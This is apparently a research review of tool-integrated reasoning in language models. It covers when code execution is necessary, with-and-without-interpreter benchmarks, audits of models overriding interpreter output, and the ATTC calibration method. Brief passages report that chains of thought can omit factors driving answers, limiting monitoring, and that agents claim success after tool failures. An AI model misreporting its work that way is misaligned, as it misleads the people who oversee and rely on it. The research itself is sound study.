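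To state this generally, they group trajectories that use the same core algorithm into a class [y], which represents a strategy. The cost of a trajectory is the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's writing, and the tool's inputs and outputs. A strategy is in the feasible support of a model M under budget B if at least one trajectory y′ in its class satisfies

M(y′ | x) > 0 and cost(y′) ≤ B

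Inclusion is easy to show because a feasible strategy needs only a non-zero probability, and a tool-integrated model can carry out any text-only strategy by not using the tool. Cheng and colleagues similarly treat reasoning without tools as the special case in which code actions are not allowed. Under this weak condition, however, a strategy counts as feasible even if the model would almost never use it.

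As printed, the theorem states that there is a problem size n_B such that, for any budget B, the text-only model's feasible support is strictly smaller. Read literally, this means that a single size is too large for every budget, which is false, since a budget of a billion tokens would be enough to write out ten million short checks. The proof establishes that for every budget there is a size large enough to exceed it, and the subscript in n_B suggests that Lin and Xu meant this. The corrected theorem sets no permanent boundary between what text and code can do, because a larger context window moves the boundary.

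The theorem also doesn't rule out a text-only model finding the answer, because it concerns strategies, and another strategy may be much shorter. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 in a loop, but a text-only model can use n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, prove lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens that certain problems require. The bounds hold for every strategy, within a simplified model of a transformer that limits how much information from earlier text can reach each new token. The number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input when the problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros, or whether a path connects two points in a network. If the model uses too few tokens, there are two inputs that have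 different answers but look identical to the model at every step. Other hard problems need fewer tokens. For example, the number needed to follow a chain of pointers through a long list depends on the length of the chain, not the length of the list.

These bounds don't by themselves show that an interpreter saves tokens. To count the ones with code, a model has to copy all n bits into the program, unless the sandbox can read them from a file. The same problem affects another of Lin and Xu's examples, in which a single library call solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. The system has a million coefficients, and their definition of cost includes the prompt.

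An interpreter shortens a model's reasoning most when a short question requires a long computation. Tomlinson and colleagues note that, roughly speaking, a classic theorem of computer science guarantees that for any chosen power of the input size, some problem needs a chain of thought that grows that fast. But they add that almost no useful bounds of this kind are known for specific problems. It is therefore usually impossible to prove that running code was the only practical way to solve a given competition problem.

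### Necessary and redundant execution

Lin and Xu do not discuss faithfulness, so what follows is this report's inference from their proofs. Execution counts as necessary here if the model could not have reached the result without it, whether by guessing, remembering or working in prose. Otherwise, it counts as redundant.

When execution is necessary, a correct answer is strong evidence that the model read the output. Suppose a model with the 20-bit oracle ignores the output in 99% of its runs and guesses instead. In 100 million runs, it copies the output a million times and guesses correctly about 94 times, so even in this case more than 99.99% of the correct answers come from the interpreter.

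If a model can solve a problem without running code, we can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the code's output affected it. For example, a model that can always solve the distance problem without code will answer 17 whether or not it reads the 17 that the program prints.

A correct answer is informative only if it is hard to guess, even when the computation is long. If a program checks ten million cases and prints "yes" or "no", and the two answers are equally likely, a model that ignores the program will still be right about half the time.

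Whether a model needs an interpreter also depends on the model and on what else it can do. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on multiplication. The model began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit problems when it was trained to give the product immediately, but it was almost always right when it was trained to write out the steps. An interpreter call to multiply two such numbers would be redundant for the model that writes out the steps.

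Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, give a rough estimate of how long a problem can get before reasoning in prose is no longer enough. Their puzzles require a model to find a sequence of moves from one arrangement to another while keeping track of the current state. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 78% of the puzzles needing ten moves and 34% of those needing thirty. Across twelve models, unaided accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 moves. Stronger models can probably solve longer puzzles unaided, so a tool call that was necessary for GPT-4o may be redundant for its successors.

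When some correct answers depend on the interpreter and others don't, the excess fraction, a formula from epidemiology, gives a minimum for the share that do. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) uses it to estimate how often a detail in a prompt affects a model's answers. For tools, the minimum is (p − g)/p, where p is accuracy with the interpreter available and g is accuracy without it. This assumes that having an interpreter doesn't make the model better at solving problems without it. In Guo and colleagues' permutation puzzles, accuracy was 76–94% with tools and 17–42% without. The lowest accuracy with tools and the highest without, 76% and 42%, give a minimum of about 45%. The formula can't identify which correct answers depended on having the tool.

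As with the program-aided systems, none of this proves that the code solves the right problem. In one of Lin and Xu's transcripts, a model must count the pairs (m, n), each up to 100, for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. It reduces the geometry to an equation in prose, then writes a program that looks for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. The program prints 940, which the model gives as its answer. Few models could do that search without code, so the answer very probably came from the output. But the program detects a solution by checking whether a function changes sign between two points, so it misses solutions when the function crosses zero twice between them.

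### Necessary reasoning in prose

Researchers have made a similar argument about the chain of thought itself. A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token, so any longer sequence has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that on sufficiently hard tasks some of the reasoning a model uses must appear in its chain of thought, but warns that other relevant reasoning may stay hidden. According to Bürger and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that people can monitor written reasoning when a task requires it. They attributed earlier monitoring failures to tasks that a model could do without any written reasoning, where the text could be a rationalisation of an answer it already had.

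Bürger and colleagues tested this claim with questions that Qwen3-8B almost never got right without a chain of thought. One set involved diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. The team sampled 1,000 chains of thought with a detail in the record and 1,000 without it, and used a second batch of each to avoid bias. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note about a thyroid hormone query influenced at least 24%. These details almost never appeared as reasons in the chains of thought.

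The team then tested whether these details could have affected the answer separately from the reasoning, after the necessary reasoning was complete. They kept the reasoning from a record without the detail, inserted the detail, and asked for the answer at the point where the model had settled on one. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the hormone query. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't give these details as reasons. The tasks were harmless and the models fairly small, but the results show that written reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit part of what produced it.

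The same could happen with code. Suppose a model wrote a program to make one of these diagnoses, and the patient's sex affected which hormone cut-off the model chose. The interpreter would apply that cut-off exactly, and the diagnosis would depend on the program's output, but a reader couldn't tell from the program or its output why the model chose that number.

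## Accuracy with and without the interpreter

The proofs don't show how much an interpreter helps on benchmark questions. Researchers usually measure this by scoring a model on the same questions with and without the interpreter. If the score is higher with the interpreter and nothing else differs, access to the interpreter changed some of the answers.

### Up to 256 attempts

Lin and Xu made this comparison with Qwen3-8B. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train it to use Python. They then tested it on the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

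They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model writes n responses to a question and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. A question that a model solves once in 256 tries has a pass@1 of 0.4% and a pass@256 of 100%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which questions the model can solve at all.

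| Problems | Interpreter | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | No | 63.3% | 80.5% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 78.3% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | No | 51.8% | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | 68.4% | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | No | 35.9% | 51.5% | 68.4% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | Yes | 51.3% | 68.7% | 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH, one attempt with the interpreter was about as good as eight without it, and eight with it were about as good as 256 without. Because the gap never closes, Lin and Xu conclude that the interpreter lets the model solve problems it otherwise could not. At 256 attempts, the AIME gaps are only two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH provides stronger evidence, since the model solved 15.4% of the problems (about 79) only with the interpreter and 1.8% (about nine) only without it.

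Some of the successes at k = 256 may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Luck can help both models, so it's unlikely to explain the gap, but one correct answer in 256 is weak evidence that a model can solve a problem.

### The tool or the training

The interpreter may not be the only difference between the two models. Lin and Xu label the one with tools "RL trained" and the other "Qwen3 8B". They also trained a text-only version with reinforcement learning and plot its accuracy during training, but the labels suggest that their pass@k comparison used the model without this extra training. If so, part of the gap may come from the training.

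*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) separates the effect of the tool from that of training on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A text-only model trained on demonstrations solved 26.4% of the puzzles at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to 50.6% without a tool and, with the same training budget, to 56.6% with one. Training without the tool accounts for 24 of the 30 points between the first and last figures, so comparing only those two would overstate the tool's effect. The tool also helped when the model had 16 attempts, with a score of 74.0% compared with 66.6% without it.

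The problem probably affects Lin and Xu's results less at k = 256 than at k = 1. Text-only reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve few questions it couldn't already solve, so further training of this kind would probably have raised the text-only model's pass@1 more than its pass@256.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Bai and colleagues separate the effects of code and training by comparing four variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested the base model with text and with code. The version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning used text, and the version trained with tools used code. Code gave a higher pass@k than text on both years of AIME, but as k grew, the base models caught up with the trained ones or overtook them. In the 2025 preprint, the base model with code had the highest pass@k at large k. The base model has the same parameters with and without code, so training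 cannot explain its improvement with code.

For the trained model, the preprint used a different text-only condition, in which the model trained with tools had to reason without code. Accuracy fell sharply, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the model's reliance on execution. But such a model is a poor baseline, because training with tools can damage its ability to reason without them and so make the interpreter seem more helpful than it is. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on trajectories with tools, its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME, another set of competition problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and it hit the length limit in 44% of its responses.

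### Problems that do not look computational

Lin and Xu found that an interpreter helped even on problems that don't call for much calculation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, each Omni-MATH problem with the idea behind its solution, and had it rate how well the problem suits an algorithm, from 1 (fundamentally abstract) to 5 (directly solvable with a textbook algorithm). The interpreter made the most difference on problems with high scores, but it still raised pass@256 by about nine points on those scoring 2.5 or less.

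This doesn't show that code helps with abstract reasoning itself. The ratings reflect the solution Gemini saw, and there may be other ways to get the answer. Since only the final answer counts, a model can sometimes use numerical experiments to find a value that a mathematician would derive by insight. Training could also account for some of the nine points, and these are the problems where one would expect code to contribute least.

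Lin and Xu identify three ways the model used code, though they don't count how often each occurred. In one, the model reduces a problem to a computation, as in the polygon problem from the previous section. In another, it has a method but leaves a laborious calculation to the program. For a triangle problem, it set up coordinates in prose and wrote a program to calculate the vectors and the angle bisector. In both of these uses, the program computes something the model hadn't worked out in prose, so the answer probably depends on the output.

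It is less clear that the answer depends on running code when the model uses code to explore and check. One problem involves two cubic equations whose coefficients depend on positive numbers p, q, r and s. The model has to find the largest λ such that, whatever these numbers are, at least one of the equations has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model set all four numbers to 1, solved the equation by hand and found a ratio |b|/|a| of √3. It then ran three programs to find the roots for other values, which had ratios of about 5.8, about 4.9 and practically infinite. The model correctly answered √3. That answer came from the hand calculation, although a smaller ratio from the programs might have made the model reconsider.

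The model also gave a proof that the ratio is at least √3 for every non-real root, but that claim is false. With p = 1, q = 3/2, r = 2 and s = 2, one of the equations is z³ + 3z² + 4z + 2 = 0, whose non-real roots, −1 ± i, have a ratio of 1. The answer is still correct because the problem requires a suitable root in only one of the two equations.

### Other kinds of question

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, extended the comparison beyond mathematics with ReasonZoo, a benchmark of nine task types, including Sudoku-style puzzles, everyday logic, error-correcting codes and physics. They tested the same released models without tools, with a single program whose output was the answer, and with repeated calls to the interpreter before the model wrote its own answer.

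| Model | Average, no tool | Average, one program | Average, repeated calls | Puzzles, no tool → repeated calls | Physics, no tool → repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 43.0% | 41.0% | 19.4% → 43.3% | 22.0% → 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 19.9% → 43.7% | 27.0% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45.8% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 38.1% → 70.4% | 40.0% → 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 41.9% | 36.6% | 55.3% | 13.6% → 55.4% | 41.0% → 17.0% |

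Repeated calls raised the average score of all four models but lowered their physics scores. DeepSeek-R1's average fell by 5.3 points when it had to answer with a single program, although Zhao and colleagues write that models with tools consistently do better. The two smaller Qwen models did better with one program than with repeated calls, so the freedom to write their own answers did not help them overall. The two larger models did much better with repeated calls.

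Bai and colleagues also found that, within mathematics, code helped substantially with algebra, number theory and combinatorics but only slightly with geometry. They suggest that geometry depends more on setting the problem up correctly, which running a program can't do for the model. The same might be true of physics.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to determine whether tool use caused individual answers to change. They took the questions that a model answered correctly only with tools or only without them, and had another language model judge whether tool use was responsible. For Qwen3-235B-A22B with repeated calls, they report that tool use corrected the answer in about 20% of cases. They also found that tools turned a notable share of right answers into wrong ones. However, the judge had only the model's written output, which doesn't show what the model would have answered if the program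 had returned something else.

### Length and cost

Several teams report that code makes reasoning shorter. Bai and colleagues' trained model averaged 1,726 tokens per response and 34.4% accuracy across three benchmarks, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length without tools, averaged 13,831 tokens and 44.7%. But the two models learned to reason in different ways, and Bai and colleagues note that their result depends on starting from a base model. Their comparison with Qwen3-8B is even weaker evidence. They limited that model to 10K tokens, and its responses on OlymMATH, one of the three benchmarks, averaged 10,216, so the limit probably cut off nearly all of them.

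ReasonZoo compares each model's responses with and without tools, and the responses were longer with tools. With repeated tool calls, Qwen3-8B's average response length rose from 11,942 to 15,462 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's from 8,278 to 11,284. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based on several measures of efficiency, that tools reduce "overthinking", meaning unnecessary reasoning.

The first, performance-aware cost (PAC), is based on the questions that let the model reach a target accuracy with the fewest tokens. The score is 1 minus the average response length on those questions as a fraction of the 32,768-token maximum. A summary score, m-PAC, combines the scores for targets from 10% to 100%, counting any target the model can't reach as zero. It therefore depends on accuracy as well as brevity, and can improve even when responses get longer. With repeated calls, Qwen3-8B's m-PAC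 rose from 25.4% to 32.8%, while its PAC at the highest target it could reach fell from 84.9% to 80.8%.

Another measure, AUC-PCC, is the area under a curve of accuracy against token budget. With tools, it barely changed for Qwen3-8B, rising from 32.92 to 33.30. (Zhao and colleagues report this gain as 0.08, but the difference is 0.38.) For Qwen3-235B-A22B, it rose from 37.10 to 46.18. At budgets below about 8,000 tokens, tools slightly reduced accuracy because the calls used up some of the tokens.

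Zhao and colleagues also measure the share of tokens that a model uses up to its first correct answer, because they consider anything after that mostly waste. For Qwen3-8B, tools raised this share from 11.6% to 21.4%, mainly because the first correct answer came later. In the model's correct responses, that answer first appeared after 1,644 tokens with tools and 924 without, and the model then wrote about 9,000 more in either condition.

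*Beyond Accuracy* measures how much work the hardware does for each trajectory, including processing long tool outputs. Trajectories that required more work were less likely to be correct. Frequent tool use is therefore not reliable evidence of good reasoning, although the correlation may arise because harder problems need more calls and also produce more mistakes.

### What stronger models do with code

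*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared models that all had an interpreter, to find out what the better ones do differently. On SymBench, a set of symbolic reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 10.3%. Another language model labelled the habits shown in the responses. Checking results, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal each appeared in at least 96% of Qwen3-8B's responses. It revised a failed attempt in 44% of its responses, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two. It also used words such as "wait", "let" and "check" more often.

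These models differ in many other ways, so Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tested the habits directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite training solutions to include the habits, then trained three models on the original and rewritten solutions separately. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.5% on three math benchmarks with the rewritten solutions, up from 44.7% with the originals. A coding version of the model averaged 52.8%, up from 51.6%. But Qwen3-8B's average was lower with the rewritten solutions, at 65.6% compared with 74.0%, even though the model had picked up the habits. The habits can help, but they don't guarantee that a model uses the interpreter well. We also can't tell from a label such as "checking results" whether the check could have changed the answer.

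### Which answers depended on the code

Where the same model appears with and without an interpreter, the excess fraction from the previous section gives a minimum for the share of correct answers that depended on having it. Bai and colleagues tested the released Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct both ways:

| Benchmark | Without code | With code | Minimum share that depended on the interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
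| MATH500 | 75.0% | 78.8% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.1% | 25.8% | 69% |
| OlymMATH | 3.4% | 18.4% | 82% |

Most of the correct answers on the harder benchmarks needed the interpreter, while nearly all of those on MATH500 could have come from reasoning in prose. We can't tell from these minimums which answers needed the interpreter. They may also overstate the role of the programs' output, because planning a program might improve a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't use the result.

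Even a model trained to use code may get a correct answer without a successful run. Bai and colleagues examined 345 correct responses that their trained model gave to AIME problems, and in 34.5% of them the last program produced an error. Those answers must have come from an earlier output, something the program printed before it crashed, or the model's own prose. Among 615 wrong responses, 36% contained only programs that ran without errors. Bai and colleagues say flawed programs misled the model in these cases, but the figures show only whether the code ran, not whether the model followed its output.

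Lin and Xu also trained a version of their model to call the interpreter earlier. On AIME 2025, the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem, and the first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000. Accuracy did not measurably change. This could happen if the model ignored the extra outputs, or if it relied on them for results that it would otherwise have worked out in prose. The original version sometimes didn't use the interpreter at all, and those responses still count toward its accuracy with tools. On one hard question, four of its 16 responses contained no code.

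Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the text explains the answer correctly. The response to the cubic problem gets full marks for √3, although its proof is false and the number came from a hand calculation.

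## Audits of cases where reasoning and execution disagree

Accuracy scores don't show whether a model followed its code's output or overrode it. To find out, Xu and colleagues had a language model read more than 32,000 transcripts. They report results for four 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning: ToRL, SimpleTIR, Bai and colleagues' model, and VerlTool, which comes from a general framework for training models to use tools.

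For each response, the judge model received the question, the correct answer with a worked solution, and everything the tested model had written. It assigned one of three labels: the reasoning contradicted the execution result and the tested model followed its reasoning, the two contradicted each other and the tested model followed the result, or neither was the case.

Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the execution result. In over half of these conflicts, the model kept to its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues also plot the conflict rate among correct answers, but they don't state the figure, and their text discusses only the wrong answers.

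The remaining wrong answers provide little evidence about dependence on the code, because the judge's third label covers both responses in which the prose and the output agreed and responses with no code.

### Correct output, wrong answer

Xu and colleagues used a second prompt to count "Tool Ignored" cases, in which the interpreter's output was correct but the model's answer was wrong. They did this on four datasets: GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and Minerva Math (university-level science problems). These cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every model on every dataset.

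ToRL got 17.8% of MATH500 wrong, so the minimum of 15% of its errors is about 2.7% of all its responses. On Minerva, where it got 66.5% wrong, the same minimum is about 10% of responses. In these cases, the executed code's output was correct but did not determine the answer. The program was therefore probably also right in some of the cases where Bai and colleagues' model answered wrongly after an error-free run, though they think flawed programs misled it.

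However, under the second prompt, the judge is asked only whether the code's result is correct, "including correct answer and correct thinking", and not whether the model ignored it. Because the count covers only wrong answers, a correct result usually does mean that the model overrode the code. But a program can also return a correct intermediate value that the model accepts and then uses wrongly. If a program finds the right radius and the model squares it incorrectly, the judge could reasonably call the code's result correct, and the response would count as "Tool Ignored".

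### Checking the judge

Xu and colleagues don't name the judge model or report that people checked its labels. The readme of their code repository, *ATTC Tool-integrated Reasoning*, covers evaluation scripts and doesn't mention the labels either.

Even a fairly good judge could distort a rate as low as 15%. If it catches nine out of ten real cases but also applies the label to one in ten of the other errors, a true rate of about 6% would appear as 15%.

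Researchers who study longer agent transcripts have been more cautious. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents. Because even strong language models often misjudge code-related output, Claude Opus 4.6 only drafted the labels. For the failed runs, two people then reviewed each transcript independently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. (Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

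In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a reviewer labelled 224 agent transcripts without seeing the model judge's verdicts. Runs were especially hard to assess when they began with sound reasoning, used an unsuitable tool and still reached the right result. Some of the agents' accurate reports of tool failures were also labelled "hallucination". A judge that reads math transcripts could make a similar mistake if the model mentions a conflict and then resolves it properly.

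Human labelling is also practical for thousands of short responses. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 3,600 human-annotated responses to study a related problem, in which agents claim success after a tool fails. The agents did this in 22.8% of cases, and in 9.3% when instructed to be transparent. Checking a few hundred of the 32,000 math responses by hand would have been enough to estimate the judge's error rate.

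### What happens when only wrong answers count

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "systematic preference for self-generated reasoning", meaning that when a model's prose and code disagree, they expect its answer to follow the prose. Even if every label is right, this doesn't follow from their published numbers, because a model that correctly follows the interpreter usually gets the answer right, and the sample excludes responses with right answers.

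Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, and its reasoning and the interpreter disagree in 200 of them. The interpreter is right in 160 of these conflicts and the reasoning is right in 40. The model follows the interpreter three times out of four, whichever of the two is right:

| | Follows the interpreter | Keeps its own result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter right (160) | 120 correct answers | 40 wrong answers |
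| Reasoning right (40) | 30 wrong answers | 10 correct answers |

The model kept its own result in only 25% of the 200 conflicts, but those cases account for 40 of the 70 wrong answers, or 57%. If the model also gives 70 wrong answers without any conflict, half of its 140 errors contain a conflict, and "Tool Ignored" accounts for 29% of the 140. These figures are consistent with the printed results, even though this model sides with the interpreter in most conflicts.

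In this example, about 15% of the 860 correct answers contain a conflict. The audited models may prefer their own reasoning, but the percentages for wrong answers alone can't show whether they do. It would help a lot to know what share of these models' correct answers contain a conflict, and how often the models kept their own result in those cases.

Even allowing for selection, the 40 wrong answers in the top row are real "Tool Ignored" cases, in which the model overrode a correct output. Anyone relying on the program in those transcripts would be misled about where the answer came from.

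### Justified and unjustified overrides

In one of the transcripts that Xu and colleagues print, the model has to find how many sides a convex polygon has if all but one of its interior angles add up to 1070°. The interior angles of an n-sided polygon add up to (n − 2) × 180°. With eight sides the total is 1080°, which leaves 10° for the missing angle. The model wrote a program that tries each n until the missing angle is between 0° and 180°, and the interpreter returned 8.

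The model then wrote that there seemed to be an error in its reasoning or in the code, went over the problem again, and answered 12. In its last step, it noted that 10° is between 0° and 180°, but 10° is the missing angle for a polygon with eight sides. With 12 sides, the missing angle would be 1800° − 1070° = 730°, which is impossible. The model rejected the program's output of 8 without finding a fault in the program, even though its own check supported that output.

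If the program had mistakenly used n × 180° for the total, it would have returned 6. A hexagon's angles add up to only 720°, which is less than 1070°, so a model that noticed this would be right to reject the output, find the bug and answer 8. This override is justified because the model has a good reason to think the output is wrong. Without such a reason, an override is unjustified, even if the answer turns out to be correct. For example, a model that received 6 and went back to an earlier guess of 8 without checking anything would be correct only by luck.

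A model that openly overrides the interpreter's result is not necessarily unfaithful, even if its argument is bad. In the distance problem, the model saw the output and then wrote that its manual calculation had been correct after all. It was mistaken, but a reader can see that it rejected the interpreter's result and that the answer came from the prose. The account would be unfaithful if the model had written that the code confirmed 18. The audit's labels don't separate these two kinds of response, so it measures how often answers depart from execution, but not how often the text misrepresents execution.

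The broader conflict count, unlike the "Tool Ignored" count, includes cases where the model overrode a wrong tool output. If a model rightly rejects a faulty result but then makes a different mistake, the judge would record that it followed its reasoning and answered wrongly.

SimpleTIR's prompt also explicitly allows the model to override the execution result. It describes the result as "only auxiliary" and adds that "you can choose to believe or not believe it". The prompts for the other three models contain nothing similar.

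### ATTC

Xu and colleagues propose Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), a remedy that requires no further training. Software monitors the response as the model writes it and works in three steps.

When the model finishes a program, the software extracts the code. It then calculates a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned while writing that code. If the program has n tokens, the score is their geometric mean:

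C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position i. The software then compares C with a threshold (0.96 in the main experiments) and adds a sentence to the response, from which the model continues. If C is at least 0.96, the sentence expresses great confidence in the code and ends "i should believe the code execution result". If C is lower, the sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning. In the distance problem C was 0.974, so the model received the first sentence. It then wrote that it had made an error in its manual calculation, and answered 17.

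The geometric mean is more sensitive to low probabilities than an ordinary average, but one uncertain token can still barely lower the score of a long program. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and the model's highest probability is 99% for every token except one plus or minus sign, where it is 30%. The score is about 0.978, above the threshold. In a 20-token program, the same uncertain sign gives a score of about 0.933, well below the threshold.

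The formula also uses the most likely token at each position, even when the program contains a different one. ToRL and VerlTool always wrote the most likely token in these tests, so for them the two are the same. SimpleTIR and ReTool sampled with some randomness, so they could occasionally write a less likely token, and the score would not penalize the program for it.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct program, since a model can confidently write the wrong formula. Xu and colleagues tested the score by comparing it with another model's ratings of the reasoning that preceded the code, and found that the two were roughly proportional. Comparing the score with whether the output was right would have been a more direct test. Somewhat encouragingly, *The Confidence Dichotomy* reports that code interpreters can make the confidence agents express in words more accurate, whereas web search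 makes them overconfident. But this stated confidence is not derived from the probabilities of the agents' code tokens.

### What ATTC changed

ATTC raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points:

| Model | Average without ATTC | Average with ATTC | Gain | Gain on Minerva | Mean gain on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 54.8% | 60.0% | 5.2 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
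| Bai and colleagues' 7B model | 55.5% | 61.2% | 5.7 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| VerlTool-7B | 54.2% | 58.3% | 4.1 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3% | 61.3% | 5.0 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6% | 64.7% | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0% | 37.4% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1% | 55.2% | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

ReTool-32B gained the most, but about 70% of its summed gain comes from two small tests. It solved the equivalent of four more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and five more of the 40 on the 2023 AMC, an easier American competition. Xu and colleagues also argue that ATTC raises the limit of what a model can solve, because pass@32 on the 2025 AIME rose for all three models they tested, by two problems for ToRL and one for each of the others.

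The number of interpreter calls hardly changed for most models, so the gains don't come from running more code. Responses became 5% to 11% shorter in the four models with reported lengths.

ToRL and VerlTool are the most useful cases for studying what determines the answer. They always write the most likely token, so their responses should be identical with and without ATTC until the software adds its first sentence. At that point the question, the earlier prose, the program and the output are all the same, so any later difference in the answer comes from the added sentence. The text after an output can therefore determine whether the model uses that output. The design of tool-integrated reasoning allows this but doesn't prove it.

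The threshold experiments also provide the paper's best evidence that some overrides are worth keeping. Accuracy drops considerably when the threshold is so low that the software instructs the model to trust every program, and it also drops when the threshold is so high that the software instructs the model to rethink every time. The score must therefore carry some information about which outputs deserve trust. Average accuracy was stable for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98, but some individual decisions changed within that range. The programs in the distance and polygon problems scored 0.974 and 0.968, so a threshold of 0.98 would have led the software to instruct the model to reconsider two correct results.

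ATTC still left some "Tool Ignored" cases. When it works, the answer depends more on execution, but the software adds a sentence about having great confidence in the code to the chain of thought. A reader who doesn't know about ATTC would take that sentence for the model's own reasoning.

### The gains on Minerva

About two-thirds of SimpleTIR-7B's summed gain comes from Minerva, where its score rose from 30.1% to 46.7%. EvalScope's *minerva math*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 272 problems in the test set, so the model got about 45 more right.

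The model originally got 69.9% of the problems wrong. For the 16.6-point gain to come entirely from following correct outputs, "Tool Ignored" would have to make up at least 24% of those errors, even if ATTC fixed every one without causing new mistakes. That is possible because the 15% that Xu and colleagues report is a minimum. The instruction to rethink could also have corrected other errors.

Grading could also have contributed. Answers to science problems are often rounded or include units, and automatic graders can reject a correct answer because of its form. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* gives an example in which an older grader treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. Suppose the reference answer is 0.333333, the program prints that, and the model rewrites it as 1/3. A strict grader marks the response wrong, and the judge may label it "Tool Ignored" because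 the program's output was correct. If ATTC then leads the model to copy the printed output, its accuracy rises and the apparent override disappears, although the mathematics hasn't changed. Copying could just as easily lower accuracy, for example when the reference answer is 1/3 and the program prints a decimal.

Comparing model sizes makes me suspect that the gains from ATTC don't come only from better use of the interpreter. With ATTC, SimpleTIR-32B scores 5 to 8 points higher than SimpleTIR-7B on each of the other four benchmarks. On Minerva it scores almost 10 points lower, even though it was ahead before ATTC. All four 7-billion-parameter models score between 42.3% and 46.7% on Minerva with ATTC, while both 32-billion-parameter models score 36.8%. It's hard to see why the smaller models would benefit so much more on this one test if ATTC only made them rely on correct results. They may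 have had more trouble writing answers in a form the grader accepts.

Units are a less convincing explanation. DemyAgent's prompt has an instruction to leave units out of the boxed answer, and its gain on Minerva was a modest 5.1 points. But the two 32-billion-parameter models had no such instruction and gained only 6.3 and 3.0. Regrading the saved responses with a more tolerant program would show how much of the improvement is real. Until then, the gains of 2.0 to 7.8 points on the other four benchmarks are a safer guide to what ATTC achieves.

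### Larger models and the opposite mistake

The conflict audit covers no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The closest evidence on larger and commercial models comes from *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), which tested 19 models on 750 tasks that require a lookup. Each tool returns an invented value that contradicts what a model is likely to remember, such as a different stock price, and the model should use the returned value.

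Most of the models rarely ignored the tool's output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 4.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.4-Mini on 5.5% and Grok-4.3 on 1.7%. Only two older models, Llama-3.1-70B (11.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30.4%), exceeded 6%. These are percentages of all tasks, including those on which the model never called the tool. Among tasks with a call, the rate is about 38% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 6% for GPT-5.4-Mini.

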